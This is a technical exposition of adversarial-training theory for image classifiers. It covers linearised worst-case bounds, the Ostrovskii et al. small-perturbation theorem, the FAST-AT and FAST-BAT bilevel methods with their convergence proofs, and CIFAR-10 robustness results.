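Mądry and colleagues' 40-step attack on MNIST needs 41 evaluations per update. The FOSC test adds almost no computation to PGD because it uses the same input gradient as the next step. At the last perturbation, one backward pass can supply both this gradient and the parameter gradient. DDi also has to find its k weights, but this is a small quadratic problem whose size does not grow with the network. The last row varies because the program may update with either the gradient at the single worst candidate or a weighted combination of the gradients at all ten.

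Some training examples may not need a near-exact attack. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) reports that varying the perturbation strength for training samples near a decision boundary has very little effect on a model's robustness. However, this result concerns how large the perturbation may be, not how accurately the attack solves the inner problem.

The table treats K as fixed, but the theorem requires an attack accuracy κ that shrinks in proportion to ε². Under strong concavity, projected gradient ascent with ordinary gradient steps reaches that accuracy in a number of steps proportional to (L_δδ/μ)·log(1/κ), so the attack adds only a logarithmic factor to the roughly 1/ε⁴ parameter updates. The running time therefore depends on L_δδ, although the error bound does not. Without concavity, there is no comparable step count for reaching the global maximum, and a larger K may only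 bring the attack closer to the same local maximum.

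## Relying on small perturbation sets

A near-exact attack needs many gradient evaluations because the loss deviates from its linear approximation as the perturbation grows. In a small enough set this deviation is small, and a single linear model may suffice for the whole set. Ostrovskii and colleagues worked out how small the set must be for training on the linear model to solve the original problem. Their theorem requires neither concavity in δ nor a near-exact attack, but the size of set it allows depends on the tolerance ε.

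### Linearised worst cases in robust optimisation

The idea is older than adversarial training. Robust optimisation looks for a design, such as a control plan for a chemical plant, that satisfies its constraints for every value of some uncertain quantities. If θ is the design and δ the uncertainty, a constraint f(θ, δ) ≤ 0 has to hold at the worst δ, so checking it means solving the same inner maximisation. Houska and Diehl (2012), in *Nonlinear robust optimization via sequential convex bilevel programming*, describe a group of earlier methods for nonlinear constraints which assume that the uncertainty set is "small" or, equivalently, that the curvature in δ has a known bound. These methods linearise the constraint in δ and add an allowance for the error. For a Euclidean ball of radius r, this gives

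φ(θ) ≤ f(θ, 0) + r‖g‖₂ + ½L_δδr².

The first two terms are the clean loss and the gradient penalty. In the two-weight logistic model, with a ball of radius 0.141, the right-hand side is 0.411 and the true worst-case loss is 0.409.

Houska and Diehl's own bound keeps the nonlinear function and penalises the perturbation quadratically with weight γ, as in the penalised problem of Sinha and colleagues. They proved that the smallest such bound over all γ ≥ L_δδ never exceeds the linear one. In the logistic model, the bound is 0.433 at γ = 10 and 0.409, which is exact, at γ = 5.3. They also showed that the best bound is exact whenever f is quadratic in δ, even if the quadratic is not concave.

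Both bounds need an upper limit on the curvature, and Houska and Diehl concede that how to get one is often unclear in practice. The subject is still unsettled. *Nonlinear Robust Optimization for Planning and Control* (2025) finds relatively few works that deal with nonlinear dynamics and constraints. Diehl's 2026 course slides, *Robust Optimization*, present linearisation as an approximation that is conservative (it never underestimates the worst case) when the function is concave in the uncertainty.

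A conservative bound is useful to an engineer because any design that satisfies it is safe. In training, if L_δδ bounds the curvature in both directions, φ and the linearised maximum φ̂ differ by at most ½L_δδr² at every θ, so a global minimiser of φ̂ has a worst-case loss within L_δδr² of the best possible. This guarantee applies only to global minimisers, and training a neural network finds at best a nearly stationary point of φ̂. That point may not be nearly stationary for φ, because two functions can have almost equal values and very different slopes.

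### The theorem

Ostrovskii and colleagues consider a loss that is smooth in θ and δ but need not be convex in θ or concave in δ. Parameters and perturbations each range over a convex set, and the set of perturbations is also compact. For the linear approximation, their result is that a nearly stationary point of φ̂ is ε-stationary for φ if

D·min(L_θδ, √(L_θθL_δδ)) ≤ a constant times ε.

Here D is the Euclidean diameter of the perturbation set, whichever norm defines the attack. An l-infinity ball of radius r in d dimensions has D = 2r√d, which is already about 3.5 for CIFAR-10 images at r = 8/255.

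The condition limits only the smaller of the two quantities in the minimum. If coupling is weak, meaning L_θδ is at most √(L_θθL_δδ), that quantity is L_θδD. Under strong coupling it is D√(L_θθL_δδ), and L_θδ can be arbitrarily large.

The units of measurement do not affect the condition. Expressing pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies D by 255, divides L_θδ by 255 and divides L_δδ by 255², which leaves both products unchanged. The condition also does not become harder to meet as the training set grows. With n examples, the attacker chooses n perturbations at once, so the diameter of the combined set is √n times larger. But each example contributes only 1/n of the average loss, so L_θδ falls by a factor of √n and L_δδ by a factor of n, which again leaves both products unchanged.

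### From an error in the loss to an error in the gradient

The proof treats the two quantities in the minimum separately. In both cases, it compares the Moreau envelopes of φ and φ̂ at the same θ. As before, u attains the minimum in the envelope of φ, and G is that envelope's gradient; û and Ĝ are their counterparts for φ̂. Since G − Ĝ = 2L_θθ(û − u), it is enough to show that u and û are close.

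The calculation also requires L_θθ to be large enough to cover the linearised loss. This loss contains the input gradient g, so the rate at which its θ-gradient changes involves third derivatives of f.

The first half starts from the Taylor error. If the linear model is taken around any allowed perturbation, it misestimates the loss by at most L_δδD²/2 anywhere in the set, and φ̂ therefore differs from φ by at most the same amount. Adding L_θθ‖· − θ‖² turns each of the two max-functions into a strongly convex one, with modulus L_θθ. A strongly convex function rises at least quadratically away from its minimiser, so

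φ(û) + L_θθ‖û − θ‖² ≥ φ(u) + L_θθ‖u − θ‖² + (L_θθ/2)‖u − û‖²,

and the same holds with φ̂ in place of φ and u and û exchanged. Adding the two inequalities cancels the squared distances to θ and leaves

L_θθ‖u − û‖² ≤ [φ(û) − φ̂(û)] + [φ̂(u) − φ(u)] ≤ L_δδD².

Hence ‖u − û‖ ≤ D√(L_δδ/L_θθ), and multiplying by 2L_θθ gives

‖G − Ĝ‖ ≤ 2D√(L_θθL_δδ).

Because of the square root, the resulting error in the gradient shrinks only like D, while the Taylor error in the loss shrinks like D². With L_θθ = 1, an error of 0.0001 in the loss can still move the envelope gradient by 0.028.

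### Comparing the gradients directly

The second half does not use the values of the loss. At any fixed θ, changing the perturbation between allowed values changes ∇_θ f by at most L_θδD. The θ-gradient of the linearised loss is ∇_θ f at the expansion point plus the mixed-derivative matrix M times a displacement. Since M has norm at most L_θδ, this gradient is within L_θδD of ∇_θ f at the expansion point. The θ-gradients of the linearised and true losses therefore differ by at most 2L_θδD, whichever perturbations the two attackers choose.

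At û, the vector Ĝ is a weighted average of linearised gradients at tied maximisers. Let h be the true θ-gradient at a worst perturbation for û. Then ‖h − Ĝ‖ ≤ 2L_θδD, and h − Ĝ is a subgradient at û of the strongly convex function that u minimises. For a strongly convex function of modulus L_θθ, a subgradient of length s occurs only within a distance s/L_θθ of the minimiser. This gives ‖u − û‖ ≤ 2L_θδD/L_θθ and

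‖G − Ĝ‖ ≤ 4L_θδD.

Together the halves yield

‖G‖ ≤ ‖Ĝ‖ + D·min(4L_θδ, 2√(L_θθL_δδ)).

If the expansion point is the centre of a ball, as in adversarial training, no perturbation is further than D/2 from it and both constants halve.

The gradient comparison is crude. It uses only the fact that both perturbations lie in a set of diameter D, so it would hold even if the linearised attacker chose perturbations at random. This affects what the theorem can justify.

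### How close to tight the condition is

A one-dimensional example shows that the diameter really does have to shrink in proportion to ε. Let

f(θ, δ) = −θ²/2 + θδ − 4δ², with δ between −0.05 and 0.05.

The constants are L_θθ = 1, L_θδ = 1 and L_δδ = 8, and the diameter is 0.1. Since 1 is less than √8, coupling is weak. Linearising at δ = 0 removes the last term, and the maximum of what remains is

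φ̂(θ) = −θ²/2 + 0.05|θ|.

At θ = 0.05 its slope is −0.05 + 0.05 = 0, so this point is exactly stationary for the linearised problem. The true attacker, however, pays for large perturbations through −4δ² and chooses only δ = θ/8. For |θ| ≤ 0.4 the true max-function is therefore

φ(θ) = −7θ²/16,

with slope −0.044 at θ = 0.05. To find the envelope gradient, minimise −7u²/16 + (u − θ)² over u. The minimiser is u = 16θ/9 = 0.089, and the envelope gradient is 2(0.05 − 0.089) = −0.078.

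For a general diameter D, the same calculation at θ = D/2 gives an envelope gradient of −7D/9. A linearised solution can therefore miss the tolerance ε once D exceeds 9ε/7. With a centred expansion, the proof gives a bound of 2D here. The best possible constant for weak coupling therefore lies between 0.78 and 2, and a better proof could not change the bound's proportionality to D.

Gradient descent is unlikely to stop at θ = 0.05, which is a local maximum of φ̂. The behaviour between 0 and 0.05 is more troubling, because φ̂ increases there while φ decreases. Descent on the linearised problem therefore moves θ towards zero, whereas descent on the true problem moves it away. The linearised run ends at θ = 0, which is a local minimum of φ̂ but a local maximum of φ. This does not contradict the theorem, because the envelope gradient of φ is also zero at a smooth local maximum.

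The linear model fails here because the input gradient is small. At θ = 0.05 the gradient is also 0.05, but curvature changes it by as much as 0.4 between the centre and the edge of the interval. The linear model therefore places the maximum at the edge when the true maximum is close to the centre. On a box, this cannot happen if every coordinate of g is larger in absolute value than L_δδD/2. No coordinate of the input gradient then changes sign anywhere in the box, so the FGSM corner is the exact worst perturbation. The logistic model with r = 0.1 meets this condition, since its input gradient has entries of size 0.538 and 0.269 and L_δδD/2 is 0.177. But the theorem has to cover every θ, including those where the condition fails, and in a space with thousands of dimensions some coordinates are likely to fail it.

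For strong coupling, Ostrovskii and colleagues use a different example, in which they linearise at the edge of the perturbation set. Adversarial training normally linearises at the clean input, which is at the centre, so the example is less direct evidence about adversarial training.

### The algorithm for the linearised problem

The second of the three algorithms in the paper by Ostrovskii and colleagues handles the linear approximation. With the expansion around δ = 0, one iteration runs as follows.

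1. Compute the input gradient g = ∇_δ f(θ, 0) at the current parameters.
2. Find a perturbation δ̂ in the allowed set that maximises g·δ.
3. If coupling is weak, compute the parameter gradient of the true loss, v = ∇_θ f(θ, δ̂). If coupling is strong, compute that of the linearised loss, v = ∇_θ f(θ, 0) + Mδ̂.
4. Move θ along −v, and project the result back if the parameters have to stay in a bounded set.

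On an l-infinity ball, the second line gives δ̂ = r·sign(g). The weak-coupling branch is then exactly FGSM training, with the gradient taken over the whole training set at every update. The strong-coupling branch is the gradient-penalty step, which requires the Hessian-vector product Mδ̂. Differentiating the scalar g·δ̂ with respect to θ, with δ̂ held fixed, gives this product without forming M.

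To choose the right branch, one has to know all three smoothness constants or at least which side of the minimum is smaller. Given the condition

200·min(L_θδ, √(L_θθL_δδ))·D ≤ ε,

the algorithm finds an ε-stationary point of φ after a number of iterations of order ε⁻². The exponent is the same as for gradient descent on an ordinary smooth nonconvex loss. It is better than one would expect from the kinks in φ, since the usual analysis of subgradient methods for weakly convex functions gives ε⁻⁴.

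A short calculation for weak coupling shows where the better rate comes from. Inserting the old u into the envelope at the new parameters gives

φ_c(θ − γv) ≤ φ_c(θ) − γv·G + L_θθγ²‖v‖²,

where γ is the step size. The vector G is a weighted average of true gradients at u. Moving from u to θ changes such a gradient by at most L_θθ‖u − θ‖ = ½‖G‖, and changing the perturbation adds at most L_θδD. So

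‖v − G‖ ≤ ½‖G‖ + L_θδD.

If 24L_θδD ≤ ε and ‖G‖ > ε, then v·G is at least 0.45‖G‖² and ‖v‖ is at most 1.55‖G‖. With γ = 1/(10L_θθ), each such update lowers the envelope by at least 0.022‖G‖²/L_θθ. If the envelope starts at a height Δ above its minimum, there can be fewer than 46L_θθΔ/ε² of these updates before some iterate has ‖G‖ ≤ ε. The kinks don't prevent this decrease because the gradient jumps across them by at most L_θδD, which is no more than ε/24.

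Under strong coupling these jumps can be much larger than ε, and the update has to rely on the quality of the attack. Here the inequality for inexact attacks, v·G ≥ ½‖G‖² − 2L_θθν, is useful. On a centred ball, the linear model errs by at most L_δδD²/8 at the FGSM perturbation and by at most the same amount at the worst one. The loss at the FGSM perturbation is therefore at most ν = L_δδD²/4 below the maximum. Substituting this value shows that a short enough step along −∇_θ f(θ, δ̂) lowers the envelope whenever

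‖G‖ > D√(L_θθL_δδ).

So plain FGSM training also makes progress under strong coupling, without a Hessian-vector product or the assumption on third derivatives. However, it needs a shorter step, since ‖v‖ may be far larger than ‖G‖ near a kink. If D√(L_θθL_δδ) is a small enough fraction of ε and L_δδ is positive, a step size of order 1/(L_θθ + L_θδ²/L_δδ) suffices, and the number of updates is of order (L_θθ + L_θδ²/L_δδ)Δ/ε². The number of updates still scales as ε⁻², but the factor in front grows with the square of the coupling.

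These counts are for full gradients, but practitioners train on mini-batches. The calculation still works if each example's perturbation depends only on θ and that example, because the mini-batch gradient then equals the full gradient on average. Sampling noise with variance σ² adds a term L_θθγ²σ² to each update, so the step size must fall to order ε²/(L_θθσ²) and the count rises to order L_θθσ²Δ/ε⁴. The argument fails with batch normalisation, which makes the loss on one example depend on the other examples in its batch.

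### Training without an adversary

The weak-coupling calculation does not use the fact that δ̂ maximises the linearised loss, so v could be the gradient at any allowed perturbation. If the sign in FGSM were flipped, so that the program trained on the perturbation that most lowers the linearised loss, the calculation would give the same number of updates under the same condition.

Ostrovskii and colleagues state the simplest case as a theorem of its own. Their first algorithm fixes one perturbation for the whole run and minimises the loss there. With δ = 0 this is ordinary training on clean data, and it reaches an ε-stationary point of the worst-case loss φ if

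24·L_θδ·D ≤ ε.

Under weak coupling, the published condition for the linearised algorithm, 200·L_θδ·D ≤ ε, is more than eight times stricter than the condition for ordinary training, so whenever it holds, ordinary training has a guarantee too. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer FGSM training to ordinary training in the weak-coupling case. In the one-dimensional example, the fixed perturbation δ = 0 also approximates the true slope better than linearisation does. At θ = 0.05, the true slope is −0.044, the slope of the loss at δ = 0 is −0.05, and the linearised slope is zero.

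Linearisation extends the guarantee only under strong coupling. With the published constants, it admits a larger diameter than ordinary training if L_θδ exceeds 8.3√(L_θθL_δδ). A simple case is

f(θ, δ) = (θ − 1)²/2 + 10θδ, with δ between −0.05 and 0.05.

Here L_θδ = 10, and L_δδ = 0 because the loss is linear in δ. The worst-case loss is (θ − 1)²/2 + 0.5|θ|, which has a minimum of 0.375 at θ = 0.5. Ordinary training at δ = 0 ends at θ = 1, where the worst-case loss is 0.5 and the envelope gradient is 0.33. Further training does not reduce this loss. Linearised training solves the true problem exactly at any radius, since the loss is linear in δ.

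If L_δδ were 0.01 instead of zero, √(L_θθL_δδ) would be 0.1. The linearised method would then have a guarantee up to D = ε/20 and ordinary training up to D = ε/240, a twelvefold difference. That factor depends on the smoothness constants, not on ε, so reducing ε tenfold means reducing D tenfold for both methods. This is because the square root in the first half of the proof turns the linear model's error of order D² into one of order D, the same order as the error from ignoring the attacker.

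In the logistic model with w = (2, −1) and r = 0.1, L_θδ and √(L_θθL_δδ) are both at least 0.7, and D is 0.283. The conditions then require a tolerance of at least about 4.8 for ordinary training and about 40 for the linearised algorithm. But the gradient of this model's loss with respect to its weights has length at most 1.56, so every weight vector is already ε-stationary at those tolerances. A tolerance of 0.1 would need a radius of at most 0.0021 for ordinary training and 0.00025 for the linearised algorithm.

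The theorem's error bound is loose partly because its constants cover the least favourable θ and perturbation, whereas in this model the attack never comes near a change of sign. The sharper bound for centred balls is considerably smaller at r = 0.1, but it is still at least 0.2, and the gradient of the worst-case loss at w = (2, −1) has length only 0.47. The actual errors there are smaller still. The gradient of the clean loss differs from the worst-case gradient by 0.101, and the gradient-penalty step differs from it by 0.010. The theorem cannot show that the linear model's error at this point is about a tenth of the error with no adversary.

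### Adding the quadratic term

A second-order Taylor approximation changes the exponent. Its error is at most L₃D³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the matrix of second derivatives in δ changes with δ. The same passage through the envelope gives

‖G − Ĝ‖ ≤ 2√(L_θθL₃D³/3),

so the error stays below ε if D is at most of order ε^(2/3). In general, an approximation of degree k has an error of order D^(k+1) in the loss and D^((k+1)/2) in the envelope gradient. For k = 0, this route would require D to be of order ε², and the direct comparison of gradients does better with order ε. For k = 1, both routes give order ε, and only from k = 2 does the Taylor expansion pull ahead.

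| Model of the loss in δ | Condition on the diameter | Perturbation sets | Work to reach ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (no adversary) | 24·L_θδ·D ≤ ε | any convex compact set | order ε⁻² |
| Linear | 200·min(L_θδ, √(L_θθL_δδ))·D ≤ ε | sets with an easy linear maximum | order ε⁻² |
| Quadratic | D of order ε^(2/3) | l2 balls | order ε^(−13/3) |

Ignoring constants, lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the admissible diameter to 0.01 for the linear model and 0.046 for the quadratic one. The work rises to about 10⁴ operations for the linear model and 5 × 10⁸ for the quadratic one, so a set less than five times as wide requires tens of thousands of times as much computation.

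The restriction to l2 balls comes from the inner problem. A quadratic that is not concave may have several local maxima, but its global maximum over a Euclidean ball can still be computed efficiently. This is because, by Houska and Diehl's exactness result, the penalised quadratic is concave and has the same maximum value for some multiplier γ. A box has one constraint for each coordinate, so a single multiplier is not enough, and maximising a general quadratic over it is NP-hard. The quadratic guarantee therefore does not cover the l-infinity attack that FGSM was designed for.

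## Treating the attack as the lower level of a bilevel problem

The small-set theorems treat a one-step attack as a rough answer to the inner maximisation and bound the damage. Zhang and colleagues describe the same attack as the exact answer to a simpler problem. In their account, single-step training solves a bilevel problem, in which the attacker and the model have different objectives:

minimise over θ: F(θ) = f(θ, δ\*(θ)), where δ\*(θ) minimises h(θ, δ) over the allowed perturbations.

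The training loss f is the upper-level objective and h is the lower-level one. When h = −f, the attacker maximises the training loss, so F equals φ and the bilevel problem reduces to the min-max problem. Any other h still gives an allowed perturbation, so F is a lower bound on φ.

A change in θ affects F directly and also through the attack:

∇F(θ) = ∇_θ f(θ, δ\*) + Jᵀ∇_δ f(θ, δ\*).

Here J, the implicit gradient, is the matrix of derivatives of δ\* with respect to θ. FGSM and PGD training use only the first term. The second term describes how the attack changes when the model changes.

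### Single-step training as an exact solution

Zhang and colleagues analyse FAST-AT, a version of FGSM training that Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed in 2020. It draws a random starting perturbation z, computes the input gradient g there, moves every coordinate by α in the direction of sign(gᵢ), and clips the result to the allowed range. The step size α is usually 1.25r.

This perturbation is the exact maximiser of

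sign(g)·(δ − z) − (λ/2)‖δ − z‖₂², with λ = 1/α.

The expression splits into one parabola per coordinate. With t = δᵢ − zᵢ, each parabola is sign(gᵢ)t − t²/(2α), which peaks at t = α·sign(gᵢ). If the peak lies outside the allowed interval, the best allowed point is the nearest endpoint, which clipping returns. A single PGD step therefore solves this lower-level problem exactly.

The program's implicit gradient J is zero almost everywhere, because z does not depend on θ and the sign function is constant away from its jumps. ∇F therefore reduces to ∇_θ f(θ, δ\*), the gradient that FAST-AT uses.

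A gradient that is correct almost everywhere can still miss most of the change in F. In the cubic example f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3, with δ between −2 and 2, z = 0 and α of at least 2, the attack is δ = 2 for positive θ and δ = −2 for negative θ. As θ falls towards zero from above, F falls with slope 2 towards −8/3, and it then jumps to 8/3 as θ becomes negative. The gradient at positive θ contains no information about this jump.

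Zhang and colleagues conclude that gradient methods for this problem are unlikely to have strong guarantees. That is a fair judgement about F, but it does not settle whether FAST-AT can reduce φ. The earlier calculation for weak coupling works with any allowed perturbation, including one produced by a random start followed by a sign step. FAST-AT therefore has a guarantee for the min-max problem when the perturbation set is small enough, even though it exactly solves a different lower-level problem.

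### Replacing the sign by the gradient

Their own method, FAST-BAT, removes the sign. The attacker maximises

g·(δ − z) − (λ/2)‖δ − z‖₂²,

which is the quadratic model described earlier, so δ\* is z + g/λ, clipped to the allowed range. For images the range of coordinate i runs from max(−r, −xᵢ) to min(r, 1 − xᵢ), so that the pixel itself stays between 0 and 1.

The quadratic weight λ determines how many coordinates reach the edge of the box. At r = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues set λ to 255/5000, about 0.051. Starting from z = 0, a coordinate away from the pixel limits stays inside the box only if its gradient entry is below 0.0016 in absolute value. At r = 16/255, they double λ, and the threshold rises to 0.0064.

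Unlike the sign step, this attack moves when θ moves, and J is no longer zero. To find J one has to differentiate a constrained optimum. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe such an optimum. Let the lower level minimise h, the negative of the expression above, subject to the linear constraints Bδ ≤ b, with one row of B for each wall of the box. At the solution there are multipliers u ≥ 0 such that

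∇_δ h(θ, δ\*) + Bᵀu = 0,

and the multiplier of every wall that δ\* does not touch is zero. The multipliers act like contact forces: h would still decrease in some direction, but a wall stands in the way.

Let B₀ contain the rows for the touched walls. If a small change in θ does not alter which walls these are, both ∇_δ h + B₀ᵀu₀ = 0 and B₀δ\* = b₀ continue to hold. Differentiating them in θ gives

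HJ + N + B₀ᵀU = 0 and B₀J = 0,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of h in δ, N is the derivative of ∇_δ h in θ, and U is the derivative of the multipliers. Solving the first equation for J and choosing U so that the second holds yields

J = −[H⁻¹ − H⁻¹B₀ᵀ(B₀H⁻¹B₀ᵀ)⁻¹B₀H⁻¹]N.

For FAST-BAT's lower level this collapses. The linear term has no curvature in δ, so H = λI. N is −Mᵀ, where M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives of f, now taken at z. Each row of B₀ has a single entry of 1 or −1, so B₀B₀ᵀ is the identity and B₀ᵀB₀ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every coordinate at a wall. The result is

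J = (1/λ)·S·Mᵀ,

where the mask S is diagonal, with a 1 for each coordinate strictly inside its range and a 0 for each coordinate at an edge. A coordinate pressed against a wall stays there when θ changes slightly, and a free coordinate moves by 1/λ times the change in its gradient entry.

Zhang and colleagues derive this formula less directly. They write H as λI plus the Hessian of the attack loss, then set that Hessian to zero, reasoning that ReLU networks are nearly piecewise linear in their input. The linearised loss in their problem already has zero Hessian, so the approximation matters only if the lower level keeps the network's full loss. They tested the approximation by also computing the formula with the Hessian included. This raised accuracy under PGD from 48.83% to 49.13% at r = 8/255 and from 27.69% to 27.82% at 16/255, and increased the time per epoch from 61.4 to 82.6 seconds.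 The results also changed little for networks with the smooth activations Softplus and Swish.

The published formula makes two other approximations that get less attention. It evaluates the mixed derivatives at δ\*, although those of the linearised objective should be evaluated at z. It also treats z as fixed, but in the version that performed best, z is the result of a gradient step at the current θ. The formula therefore omits the part of the attack's dependence on θ that comes through z.

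They prefer the KKT conditions to the chain rule because the projection is not differentiable everywhere. For a box constraint, however, both methods give the same derivative at the same points. Projecting onto a box clips each coordinate, and clipping has slope 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. Clipping has no derivative when a coordinate is exactly at a bound. The KKT argument also fails there, because the set of active constraints can change.

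### The two-term update

Putting J into the chain rule gives the FAST-BAT update:

θ ← θ − α₁∇_θ f(θ, δ\*) − (α₂/λ)·M·S·∇_δ f(θ, δ\*).

The first term is the usual step on a perturbed example. The second needs one Hessian-vector product, as the gradient penalty does, but here the vector is the input gradient at the attacked image, with the coordinates at the edges set to zero. When α₁ = α₂, this is gradient descent on F, apart from the approximations just described.

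In the two-weight logistic model with λ = 4 and z = 0, only the second coordinate is free. The extra term, evaluated at z, is (−0.016, −0.038). Adding it to the direct gradient of (−0.292, −0.346) gives (−0.308, −0.384), which is the exact gradient of F here. The gradient of the true worst-case loss φ lies about halfway between the direct gradient and this sum, so the extra term brings the update no closer to it.

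As λ goes to zero, g/λ grows until it pushes every coordinate with a nonzero gradient past its bound. The solution is then the FGSM corner, the mask is zero, and the extra term disappears.

The transition is more of a problem near a sign change. In the cubic example with z = 0, the attack is θ/λ clipped to the range from −2 to 2. It moves from −2 to 2 as θ goes from −2λ to 2λ, and F changes by 16/3 over that range of θ, whatever the value of λ. As λ approaches zero, the range narrows and the slope steepens into the jump that FAST-AT's gradient misses.

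The extra term also needs a reason to exist, since Danskin's theorem says that the attack's reaction has no first-order effect on the worst-case loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that constraints change this: at a corner of the box the input gradient is not zero, so the second term should survive even when the attacker maximises the training loss itself. Their own KKT equations lead to the opposite result. With h = −f, the first equation gives ∇_δ f = B₀ᵀu₀, and therefore

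Jᵀ∇_δ f = (B₀J)ᵀu₀ = 0,

because B₀J = 0. Coordinates with a nonzero gradient are at a wall and do not move; coordinates that move have a zero gradient. The term is nonzero in FAST-BAT because δ\* maximises a surrogate for the training loss. It would also be nonzero if the attacker pursued a different goal altogether, such as a difference between class scores.

In practice the extra term gets very little weight. Zhang and colleagues set α₂/λ to 0.1α₁, which makes α₂ about 0.5% of α₁ at r = 8/255 and about 1% at r = 16/255. The resulting direction is far from the gradient of F wherever the second term is large.

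### What the convergence proof covers

The proof treats FAST-BAT as stochastic gradient descent on F with one learning rate for both terms. It assumes that F is smooth, meaning that ∇F changes at a bounded rate. It also allows the mini-batch gradient to have a variance and a bias β, the average difference between the mini-batch gradient and the full one. With a learning rate of order 1/√T, the average of E‖∇F‖² over T updates is then at most

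a term of order 1/√T, plus 4‖β‖².

Longer training does not reduce the second part of the bound, so the bound goes to zero only if the bias does, for instance because the batch grows during training. If every batch contains the whole training set, the bias and variance are both zero and the bound is of order 1/T.

In their proof, Zhang and colleagues attribute the bias to multiplying two derivatives computed on the same mini-batch, but this causes bias only if the network uses batch normalisation, as the residual networks in their experiments do. Without it, each example's product uses only that example's derivatives and perturbation, so the mini-batch average is unbiased.

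Smoothness is the harder assumption to justify. In the cubic example with λ = 1 and z = 0, the attack is δ\* = θ for θ between −2 and 2, so F(θ) = θ² − θ³/3, with slope 2θ − θ². At θ = 2 the attack reaches its bound and the slope jumps from 0 to 2. At θ = −2 the slope jumps from −2 to −8. F therefore has no finite smoothness constant, and the first inequality of the proof fails for short steps across θ = 2. The downward jump at −2 also means that F is not weakly convex, so switching to the Moreau envelope does not repair the argument. For an image classifier, such a kink occurs wherever the attack on any training image reaches its bound in any of the image's thousands of coordinates.

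ReLU units add a further problem because the input gradient g jumps when a unit switches on or off, and the attack δ\* can jump with it. The quadratic term makes δ\* a continuous function of g, but this helps only if g is a continuous function of θ.

Even a flawless proof would establish only convergence to a stationary point of F, which may not minimise φ. In the cubic example with λ = 1, the best model is at θ = 1, where φ has its minimum, but F has its global minimum at θ = 0. The slope of F at θ = 1 is 1, so descent on F moves from there towards θ = 0.

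The small-set argument can supply part of what is missing. At a free coordinate, gᵢ = λ(δᵢ\* − zᵢ), so the masked gradient at z has length at most λD. Moving from z to δ\* changes this gradient by at most L_δδD. If λ ≥ L_δδ, the extra term therefore has length at most 2L_θδD. Under weak coupling, the two-term update then decreases the envelope of φ in the same way as FGSM training, but with the condition 72·L_θδ·D ≤ ε in place of 24·L_θδ·D ≤ ε. This argument doesn't require F to be smooth, but its upper bound on D is a third of the bound for ordinary training on clean data, so it gives no theoretical reason to add the term.

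### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 20 epochs, kept the most robust version from each run, and averaged the results over ten runs. FAST-AT-GA is FAST-AT with a penalty that keeps the input gradients at nearby points aligned. PGD-7 is training on seven-step PGD attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent and total training time. Each model was trained and tested at the same radius.

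| Method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-AT | 82.39 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 12.49 | 7.7 |
| FAST-AT-GA | 79.71 | 43.24 | 58.29 | 17.97 | 25.1 |
| FAST-BAT | 79.97 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 18.79 | 20.5 |
| PGD-7 | 81.43 | 47.05 | 61.55 | 22.99 | 121.5 |

FAST-BAT has the best robust accuracy of the three fast methods at both radii, but PGD-7's is higher by 1.9 points at 8/255 and by 4.2 at 16/255. The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy also changes at the larger radius, where FAST-BAT's clean accuracy is 6.6 points higher than PGD-7's. FAST-AT's clean accuracy at 16/255 had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across runs.

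PGD-7 took almost 16 times as long as FAST-AT, although it needs only four times as many gradient evaluations. Something else, perhaps numerical precision, must explain the rest of the difference, so FAST-BAT's sixfold speed advantage over PGD-7 is probably only partly due to the algorithm.

Training on two PGD steps is a closer comparison, since FAST-BAT takes one gradient step to find z and a second to find δ\*. Two-step training reached 41.73% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 15.40% at 16/255, about 3.4 points below FAST-BAT in each case. Its clean accuracy at 16/255 was 68.04%, almost the same as FAST-BAT's. So a second step by itself restores the clean accuracy that FAST-AT loses, and FAST-BAT adds some robustness.

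Which part of FAST-BAT adds it is harder to determine. Zhang and colleagues varied the centre of linearisation z at 16/255 and measured accuracy under 50 PGD steps with ten restarts:

| Centre z | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, without the sign | 68.16 | 27.69 |
| Uniformly random point | 43.42 | 21.25 |
| Random corner of the box | 62.19 | 16.50 |
| One sign step of size r/2 | 75.30 | 19.42 |

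When the centre z is chosen uniformly at random, as in FAST-AT, FAST-BAT suffers catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. Its two accuracies are then slightly below FAST-AT's 44.15% and 21.83%. Replacing the sign with the gradient and adding the implicit term do not improve the results unless z comes from a gradient step. When z comes from a sign step, FAST-BAT is less robust than two-step PGD training, which reached 24.30% in the same test.

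The other sensitivity tests do not establish what the implicit term contributes. When 1/λ rose from 500/255 to 2500/255, accuracy under PGD increased from 19.02% to 27.69%, then fell to 25.32% at 3500/255. But α₂ changed along with λ in these runs. Three of the four robust accuracies in the separate test of α₂ match values from the λ test, so the two tests do not appear to be independent. A run with α₂ = 0 and everything else unchanged would measure the term's contribution directly, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

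### Smoothing the kinks with random perturbations

Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2023) later addressed the kinks in *Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*. They show that F is in general not differentiable when the lower-level problem has linear constraints, and they add a small random linear term q·δ to the lower-level objective. In FAST-BAT's box, this changes the attack to z + (g − q)/λ, clipped as before. At a given θ, a coordinate is exactly at its kink only if qᵢ takes one particular value, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

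F is then differentiable at the given θ with probability one. If the lower level is strongly convex with modulus μ, the term moves the attack by at most ‖q‖/μ, so F changes by at most ‖q‖/μ times a bound on the gradient of f. FAST-BAT's modulus is λ, so a small λ makes the method more sensitive to q.

However, a fixed q moves the kinks without removing them. In the cubic example with λ = 1 and q = 0.01, they shift from −2 and 2 to −1.99 and 2.01. The slope still jumps at these points, and gradient descent can still cross them. Khanduri and colleagues therefore prove rates for an F that is strongly convex, convex or weakly convex. These assumptions about the composite objective are hard to check for a network, and the cubic example violates all three.

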